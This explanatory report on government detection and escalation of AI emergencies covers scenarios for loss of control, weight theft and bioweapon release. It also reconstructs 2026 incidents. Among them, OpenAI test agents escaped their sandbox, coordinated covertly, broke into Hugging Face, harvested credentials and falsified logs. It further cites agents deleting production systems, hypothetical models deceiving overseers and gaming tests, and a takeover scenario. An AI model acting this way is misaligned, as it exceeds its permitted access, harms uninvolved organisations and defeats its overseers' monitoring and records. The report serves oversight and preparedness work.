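# How governments can detect AI emergencies and get warnings to senior officials

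## What does it mean to detect an AI emergency in time?

An AI emergency is a situation involving an AI system that could cause severe harm and in which delay removes options for preventing or limiting that harm. The theft of an AI model is an example. Whoever has a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it, and officials cannot recall the copy. A government that learns of the theft a month late therefore has fewer options left. Job losses from automation may also turn out to be very harmful, but they do not meet the definition because a government that studies them for another month will have roughly the same choices.

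Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked how ready the US federal government was for threats of this kind. They borrowed their approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for dangers whose form and date nobody knows. They also split the work into parts that the rest of the subject depends on:

- **Detection:** government officials receive information about a threat.
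- **Escalation:** those officials recognise that the information is threatening and pass it to people senior enough to act.
- **Response:** the government intervenes to prevent, stop or limit the harm.

Each part can fail while the others work. An engineer might phone a federal tip line on Monday, which counts as detection, but the report might then sit until Friday because the person who took the call doesn't know which office handles it.

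Warning time is the time between when a government learns of a threat and when its useful options run out. A government detects an emergency "in time" if officials have enough warning time to check the report, pass it up, decide and act. How quickly a report must arrive depends on how long the options stay open, which can be less than a few hours or as long as months.

In the United States, four sets of officials would do most of this work:

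- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, the most capable of the day.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect critical infrastructure and runs a platform for reporting incidents.
- The intelligence agencies collect information on foreign governments and groups, including any that plan to steal a model.
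- The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body through which the president and senior officials decide security matters.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), though much writing on the subject still uses the older abbreviation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center's staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing its research. The move may leave fewer steps between a worrying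 test result and a senior official, but without a permanent head, it is less clear who would report the result.

### Three scenarios, and when the options close

Wasil and colleagues wrote three scenarios and, for each, asked how the government would find out and what it could still do. They chose the scenarios for plausibility and did not assign probabilities. The scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI systems could speed up AI research and that methods for controlling the systems could lag behind their abilities. Wasil and colleagues concede that some of the threats become considerably less likely if all five assumptions turn out to be false.

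In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI company's existing model already makes its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest that the successor it is developing will make it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, and that it can tell when it is being tested, which undermines the tests themselves. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would build such a system anyway. The company hands more and more of the research to the model, fewer employees understand the experiments, and within a few days to a few months the system far surpasses top human scientists. The system, whose earlier versions designed most of the security meant to contain it, eventually attempts a takeover.

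In the scenario, the company's researchers are the first to know. Some of them worry about national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone there would take them seriously. Officials have heard of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop in which AI improves AI, but they are more concerned about China and the misuse of AI. The best time to intervene is before that loop starts, well before any takeover. Once warning signs appear, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the model's weights and convene AI and security experts within 48 hours. They admit that their takeover story is unlikely as told, but the case for early warning depends only on a jump in the speed of research that insiders can see and outsiders can't.

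The theft scenario involves the same model but a more careful developer, which decides to pause for some months until its safeguards are ready. A foreign state learns of the model and steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. It uses the model to build stronger ones, then either loses control of them or uses them for cyber and military attacks. Intelligence agencies may know first, if they pick up foreign communications about the plan, though a company might also notice something. Once the thief has copied the weights, almost no options remain. A theft is easier to discover after it has happened, but discovering it then is much less useful, so governments need to detect the intention to steal the weights.

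In the biological-weapons scenario, a company whose leaders think the dangers of AI are overblown prepares to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Its tests show that the model could help people develop such weapons, so its engineers add safeguards. Several scientists object that some new technique might get round the safeguards, but the executives publish the weights anyway. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way to do it. Employees are again the first to know, but before the release they have only a doubt, which is harder to report than a finding. The government loses its options on release day, months before anyone can demonstrate the danger. Officials in this scenario have had several briefings on AI and biological weapons and take the threat seriously, but they have little idea how to intervene.

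In each case, the government loses its best options before there is any visible harm. An official who waits for confirmed damage will therefore always be too late to use them. The evidence available while action is still useful will look weak. It might be a test score, an employee's unease, or an intercepted message.

Later work supports the claim that companies hold much of the evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting out-of-control AI from public information. It concludes that such monitoring is worth building but cannot by itself detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most telling traces, such as internal logs, are private. The paper also points out that most safety testing happens before release, and that much less attention goes to what a system does once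 an institution is using it, a period the 2024 scenarios cover only briefly. According to the paper, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 decided it would be efficient to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Staff at the organisation using the model may be the first to know about such a failure, and it may never have occurred to them that they could have something to report to a national security official.

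### The gaps, and the questions left open

Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage, including detection. They noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report their plans, security measures and safety test results, but not an alarming ability noticed during training, outside any formal test. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Government testers also depended on companies volunteering access to their unreleased models. The government's newer arrangements are still voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 and did not publish.

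The account of escalation is the more original part of the analysis. A junior official who receives a credible report may not know where to send it, or may send it to a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters and dismisses it. Officials in Washington need little explanation of why a model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous, but a model that makes AI research ten times faster may well sound like good news to them. Even a senior official who is properly alarmed may not know whom to call or how to rank the report against others.

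They found that national security officials had only recently begun to consider many of these scenarios, and that AI was not among the risks in the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's review of its disaster readiness. They thought the government might have only days or weeks to act. They proposed measures ranging from regular interviews with company employees to a dedicated preparedness office.

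They ended with three questions for others to answer. What information would a government need to detect time-sensitive threats robustly? How should officials process it so that a credible warning reaches senior national security staff? Who will quickly brief those staff on risks that are not intuitive, such as loss of control? They added that some knowledge, such as where the major AI data centres are, is useful only if the government has it beforehand.

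Most of these questions were still unanswered a year later. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

The 2024 paper reasons from invented scenarios rather than from drills or records of real warnings, so it can show where a message might get stuck but not how often or for how long. It gives little space to false alarms. It also says that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation, which is hard to reconcile with some of its recommendations, such as confining the weights of certain models to data centres cut off from the internet. Such measures would cost developers much more than interviews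 and tip lines, and a government would want firmer evidence before imposing them.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Misbehaviour alone doesn't qualify. Loss of control would require a combination of systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so.

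According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about the likelihood because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some expect that systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first, while others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

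*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. The passive kind could be just as serious, but it seldom has a date after which it is too late to act, so emergency warning is mostly about the active kind.

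Definitions also differ in how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI with an earlier edition of the safety report. The code refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On that wording, they argue, loss of control arguably happens already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The earlier report required "no clear path to regaining control", which excluded the database case and left it unclear whether an event would count if recovery were possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition does count such cases.

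Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They rated those 12 on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic loss as a proxy for both.

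| Degree | What happens | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Losses below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering; containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | Losses above about $1.4 billion, short of existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

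The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion; Stix and colleagues adjusted the sum for inflation. The three degrees are useful as a vocabulary, because an official can ask a caller which one the caller means, but they are less useful for measurement. Each scenario has a single dollar estimate, which is used for both severity and persistence. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, about twenty times the lower boundary, so none of them falls near the line between a nuisance and a national event. An official who has just received a report also would not know the eventual losses.

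The looseness of the term has practical consequences. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) states that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) lists the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, carried out by OpenAI agents under test, among "loss of control incidents". The papers differ partly because the break-in happened between them and partly because they use the phrase differently. Stix and colleagues worry that careless use of the term will leave officials sceptical when a real incident occurs.

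### Counting the days

A small calculation shows how the stages fit together. Its figures are illustrative and describe no real case.

Suppose that a danger begins to develop on day 0 and that the government's useful options close on day 10. Detection takes 4 days: signs emerge inside a developer, which tells the government at once. Officials then have to verify the report, a step that Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists separately from detection. Verification, escalation, decision and execution take a day each. The sum is

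spare days = closing day − (detection + wait before reporting + verification + escalation + decision + execution)

which gives 10 − (4 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The government acts on day 8 with two days in hand. Now let the developer wait 15 days before it reports, a period that some legal deadlines allow.

| Step | Days needed | Complete, if the developer reports at once | Complete, if it waits 15 days |
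|---|---|---|---|
| Signs emerge at the developer | 4 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Report reaches the government | 0 or 15 | Day 4 | Day 19 |
| Verification | 1 | Day 5 | Day 20 |
| Escalation | 1 | Day 6 | Day 21 |
| Decision | 1 | Day 7 | Day 22 |
| Execution | 1 | Day 8 | Day 23 |
| Result against day 10 | | 2 days spare | 13 days too late |

In this example, prompt reporting gives the government six days of warning, and it needs four of them, so the report can be delayed by at most two days. With the 15-day wait, the government first hears of the danger nine days after its options have run out, and no improvement in its own procedures can help.

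Those two days are easily lost. One is lost if execution takes the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for halting development, securing the weights and convening experts. The other is lost if a report sits for a day with someone who doesn't understand it. Officials could recover a little time by alerting their superiors while the checks are still running, but their superiors would then have to deal with more reports that come to nothing.

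If the options close on day 3 instead of day 10, the whole sequence is too slow, however promptly the developer reports. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental failures, such as AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers. These are automatic interventions that engineers set up beforehand, similar to the trading halts stock exchanges use in a crash. With circuit breakers, people make the decision to intervene before day 0.

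A real government would also have to guess when its window to act would close. Of the three scenarios from 2024, only the public release of a model has a set date, which officials could ask the company for. A thief would keep the timetable secret, and the runaway in AI research could take anywhere from a few days to a few months. The company's own researchers would be best placed to estimate how long the runaway would take.

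## What did the incidents of 2026 show about government warning?

A developer can report only a danger that it has noticed. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took nine days to work out that its agents were responsible. A month earlier, US officials had been worried enough about two models from Anthropic, another frontier developer, to suspend access to them, but the government had no settled process for judging the danger.

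### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model with software tools that let it carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never planned to release.

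Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on those tasks caused much of what followed. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other notes on an internal server and used the same server to reach the internet.

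METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later studied the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Most of the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they had concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

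The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several of the company's server clusters. They also copied four private code repositories. The lasting harm seems to have been modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no tampering with its public models. But 13 hours is about a quarter of the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allowed for a federal emergency response.

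Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Day 0 is 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Date | Day | Who learned what | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | About −46 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Whom the team told |
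| 27 June | −14 | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents in the hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | Whether anyone senior heard |
| 5 July | −6 | Responders found that agents had taken over the internal server | Why the earlier sightings had not reached the leaders in charge |
| 11–13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Exactly when Hugging Face noticed; its notice gives only "earlier this week" |
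| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face told the public, having already told law enforcement; it did not know whose model was responsible | Which agencies it told, and on what day; its notice gives neither |
| 17 July | 6 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | Whether anyone at OpenAI already suspected its agents |
| 19 July | 8 | A security alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems | |
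| 20 July | 9 | The two companies compared evidence and made the connection | Whether OpenAI told any authority that day |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI told the public | |
| 23 July | 12 | A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, knew of the incident | Who had briefed Kratsios, and when |

### Where the early signs stopped

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in. On 27 June, responders worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. Eight days later, after heavy agent activity had disabled the server, the leaders handling the incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Their teams took the server offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

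Staff at the developer detected the problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Wasil and colleagues had feared this kind of escalation failure inside government. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". A government that depends on a company's leaders for warning will hear only what those leaders have heard, and in June even a prompt and honest chief executive might have had nothing to report.

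OpenAI found another warning sign when it reviewed its training records after the incident. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and some had earned rewards for doing so, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The alert that finally worked came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Over the next four and three-quarter hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and removed the agents' accounts early on 20 July.

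OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI studied this incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot such behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a new case. Even if the claim is right, a day would have been enough for OpenAI to halt the test but probably not for a government to step in. A warning useful to officials would have had to come from the sightings in May or June.

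### When did the government find out?

The first known report to any US authority came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its notice of 16 July mentions "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Several outlets repeated this, all relying on Reuters. OpenAI told Reuters that the agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

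The accounts also differ on when OpenAI understood what had happened. Fox Business relays that OpenAI realised after reading the notice of 16 July. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, also drawing on Reuters, reports that staff found evidence of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's own report says the company made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. These versions may be compatible if somebody suspected a connection on the 16th and the company had proof on the 20th, but OpenAI maintains that it still had no indication of one on 19 July.

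Hugging Face could not have told the FBI the most important fact, which was that its attacker was a test that had got out of hand. On 16 July the company did not know which model had attacked it, and thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one. An investigator reading that description would look for a criminal or a foreign state. An investigator who knew about the test would telephone the developer and have the test shut down.

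Hugging Face's evidence did contain a clue, the name of an OpenAI server, which the company reported to OpenAI on 20 July. Neither company's account makes clear when Hugging Face first saw the name or whether it shared the name with the authorities. On 16 July, an official with the right contacts could have asked every frontier developer to search its own test logs. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the request would have come three days before the agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

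OpenAI's contacts with the government are harder to trace. Its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) described working with Hugging Face, outside advisers and the supplier of the faulty software, but neither the announcement nor its summary of 26 August mentioned notifying any public authority. Neither company's July statement refers to CISA or CAISI, whose work is closest to this kind of incident. OpenAI may still have told officials privately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week of the July announcement to press for the quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

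The remark about Kratsios does not settle the matter. A news report republished by Representative Lieu's office describes the briefing as being about "OpenAI's disclosure", which suggests that the White House may have learned of OpenAI's role no earlier than the public did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reportedly said that the state's office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. It is not clear which day he meant by "the start".

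The incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. No federal law required a report.

### What the investigations added

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. That was far too much to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis and describe these agents as often unreliable.

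The investigators evaluated records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. The agents did this because they expected the scorer to read the records. An official who obtains a developer's logs after an incident would therefore have to ask whether the AI system could have altered them.

OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The company could also remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The main limitation for government warning is that the study excluded both the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. METR could describe what the agents did in July, but it could not check OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June.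 Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees, would be better placed to check that account.

METR's investigators acknowledged that while drafting their report, they knew a harsh one might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stood by their conclusions, but a government would not want a report like this to be its only source of information.

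Members of Congress also tried to find out what had happened. On 31 July, ten days after the disclosure, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman asking for a briefing. In September, the Office of Representative Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs.

The Senate letters came in the second week of September. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and for the date on which the board's safety committee learned of the breaches. The office also cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known of the posts by June. If so, the company had another early sign that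 its own timeline omits.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that oversees disaster management, sent 16 questions of his own (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (CyberScoop, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

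State attorneys general had more power to compel answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's served one on 30 September. On 16 November, California sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance. It asked the court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

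The complaint also covers other incidents. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the claim yet, and the total doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Many may have been brief escapes that hurt nobody. But if the figures are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have known about no more than a third of the cases. Investigators learned the higher number only after the damage in July, too late to warn officials of that incident, though it can help them prepare for the next one.

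*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who objected that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic later found similar cases in its own records.

### A serious warning, or a mistake in a test?

Covino and colleagues call the July event the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. No person chose the target or asked the models to escape. They distinguish it from two earlier cases involving Anthropic's model Claude. In a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign of November 2025, Claude carried out most of the operations, but people directed it. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke out of its sandbox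 after a simulated user told it to, and it did not go on to attack anyone.

Others were more worried about incidents the public had not seen. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Scanlon and Egan, cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the METR investigation. He argues that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while incidents confined to a lab's own systems can stay hidden. California's figures, if they hold up, fit his argument well. OpenAI now also describes the event as a "warning shot".

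A milder reading is that the lesson is mainly to build better sandboxes. Much of the support for this reading comes from OpenAI's first statement. The company had deliberately turned off safeguards, as a test of maximum ability requires. It had given the agents hacking tasks, some of which were impossible, and the agents were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers.

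The milder reading explains much of why the agents got out, but not why nobody understood for weeks what they were doing, which is what matters for warning. OpenAI's experiments that July launched tens of thousands of agents, so some could still misbehave even after the hundredfold reduction. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

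Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the event was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could regain control at a bearable cost. OpenAI had shut down the known models from the family responsible by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. The event looks like a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. It was therefore a fairly easy case for the warning system. The agents were not trying to stay free after the test, and the victim was a technology company with the skill to detect them. A hospital or a water utility might have taken much longer to notice.

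### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released its Mythos model on a restricted basis in spring 2026. On 12 June, the administration suspended access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CyberScoop describes the measure as a Commerce Department order suspending access for any foreign national, which suggests that officials were worried about who could use the models rather than about the models escaping control. Anthropic objected, and access returned on 30 June.

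| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos on a restricted basis |
| 12 June | The administration suspends access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Access returns |
| 4 August | Five senators criticise the way the administration handled the matter |

The senators, all Democrats, compared this case with the one in July. They wrote in a public letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) that the government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge, and they also objected to how the administration had restricted access to Anthropic's models. They thought officials had done too little about OpenAI and too much about Anthropic, and blamed an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" for both.

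The senators' main complaint about June was that companies could not see how officials reached the decision. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) calls the process a "black box" and warns that customers who fear sudden interruptions may turn to Chinese models. As evidence, the senators point out that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since a share price can rise for many reasons, but their concern about the process is reasonable. If officials do not explain what evidence led them to act, a developer cannot tell which findings it should bring to them next time, and outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a sensible precaution or a false alarm.

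The senators also drew on Hugging Face's experience during the attack. The company first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. The senators suggested that American developers might be overcorrecting in response to an opaque government process. Hugging Face blamed the safeguards but did not say why the developers had made them so strict, so the link to the events of June is a guess. Whatever the reason, an agency that receives a report like Hugging Face's would need to have arranged beforehand to use a model that will examine an attack.

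*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that by early August the White House had turned its ad hoc reviews into a more formal process, though much of it remained secret (Coleman, 2026). Another idea after the Mythos episode was a fusion centre, an office where several agencies would pool and assess their information.

The two cases exposed different problems, and a single reform is unlikely to fix both. With Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government needed a way to weigh what it knew, and faster reporting would not have provided one. In July, officials would have needed information that had not even reached the right people inside OpenAI, and a better review process would not have helped without it. The new process encourages companies to share models shortly before their public release. That would cover models like the two that officials suspended in June, but not the model that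 did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release. Covino and colleagues, like CNAS, want the White House to extend its framework to models that developers use only internally.

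## What would a government need to know?

A frontier developer generates far more records than any government office could read, and most of them would not affect what officials do. Officials can narrow the search by listing the decisions they might face and asking which facts would change each one. For example, an official deciding whether to ask a developer to pause work on a model needs to know whether the model can deceive its overseers, but probably doesn't need to know how many customers the company has.

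Officials can seldom observe the deciding fact directly, so they look for indicators, which are observable facts whose appearance or change suggests that a particular threat is more likely. For example, a foreign intelligence service will hide its plan to steal a model, but someone may notice its officers approaching a developer's engineers.

The table below starts with decisions and then lists the indicators relevant to each. Five of its eight rows concern loss of control, because officials have the least experience of it. Nobody has measured the timings, which are rough judgements based on the 2024 scenarios of Wasil and colleagues and on the incidents of 2026.

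| Threat and decision | Facts that would change the decision | Indicators | How early they appear | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control:** ask a developer to pause a project? | Whether the next model could get round its overseers | Capability results: tests of long tasks, research, hacking and deception | Months ahead, if someone tests the model before internal use | Models may behave differently under test; tidy tasks may flatter them |
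| **Loss of control:** prepare for a sudden jump in research speed? | How much of the research AI does, and whether progress is accelerating | Trend in capabilities, spending on agents, experiments run, staff time | Weeks to months ahead | Activity can rise without progress; extra computing power can look like AI's help |
| **Loss of control:** which systems to isolate first? | How many agents run inside the developer, and what they can reach | Number of agents, their credentials, internet access, power to approve their own changes | From the first day of internal deployment | Actual access may be wider than the written permissions |
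| **Loss of control:** treat an incident as an emergency? | Whether an agent defies instructions, hides it and resists being stopped | Unexpected connections, use of stolen credentials, altered logs, messages between agents | Hours or days ahead; sometimes weeks, if staff follow up an oddity | Staff may dismiss a real sign as a bug, or mistake a badly built test for intent |
| **Loss of control:** accept the developer's assurance that it has control? | How much of its agents' activity the developer can see | Unmonitored runs, unanswered alerts, planted attacks that the monitor misses | Months ahead, if someone tests the monitor | A quiet monitor may mean good behaviour or a blind spot |
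| **Stolen weights:** warn the developer, tighten security or disrupt the thief? | Who wants the weights, who could help them, and whether a copy has left | Intercepted plans, approaches to staff, odd access to the files, large outgoing transfers | Weeks or months for a plan; hours or less for a transfer | Spies take an interest in many companies; a transfer may be an ordinary backup |
| **Cyber attack:** restrict a model or alert defenders? | Whether the model gives attackers something new, and whether repairs are ready | Hacking tests, suspicious accounts, attacks at unusual speed | Weeks before release for tests; days or less for an attack | Defenders use the same skills; investigators may suspect the wrong model |
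| **Biological attack:** ask a developer to delay a release? | Whether the model helps people past the hard steps, and whether its safeguards can hold | Trials of people working with and without the model; attempts to strip its safeguards | Only tests finished before the release date leave every option open | A good written answer is not laboratory skill; unbroken safeguards may still break |

A foreign intelligence service might spend months recruiting an insider, who could then copy a model's files within hours. An alarm on large transfers could interrupt the copying, but it gives almost no advance warning. Earlier signs, such as recruitment attempts, are weaker evidence because most foreign interest in a technology company never leads to the theft of a model.

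When deciding whether to restrict a model that could aid cyber attacks, officials need to know both its test results and how quickly defenders could use the model, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. For biological weapons, a worrying test result can still help officials prepare hospitals and police even if it arrives after the model's release.

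### Reading a capability result

Capability results can give the longest warning of loss of control. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

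METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task exactly as long as the horizon gives a chance of one half. If b is 1, a value chosen here only for easy arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 95% of the time on tasks of about 1.4 hours.

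Which success rate matters depends on the threat. A company would want a success rate of around 95% before letting a model run important experiments alone. An agent trying to break out of a sandbox needs to succeed only once and may be able to try hundreds of times, so even a low success rate could be enough.

The horizon estimates are themselves uncertain. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell from 109 days to 89.

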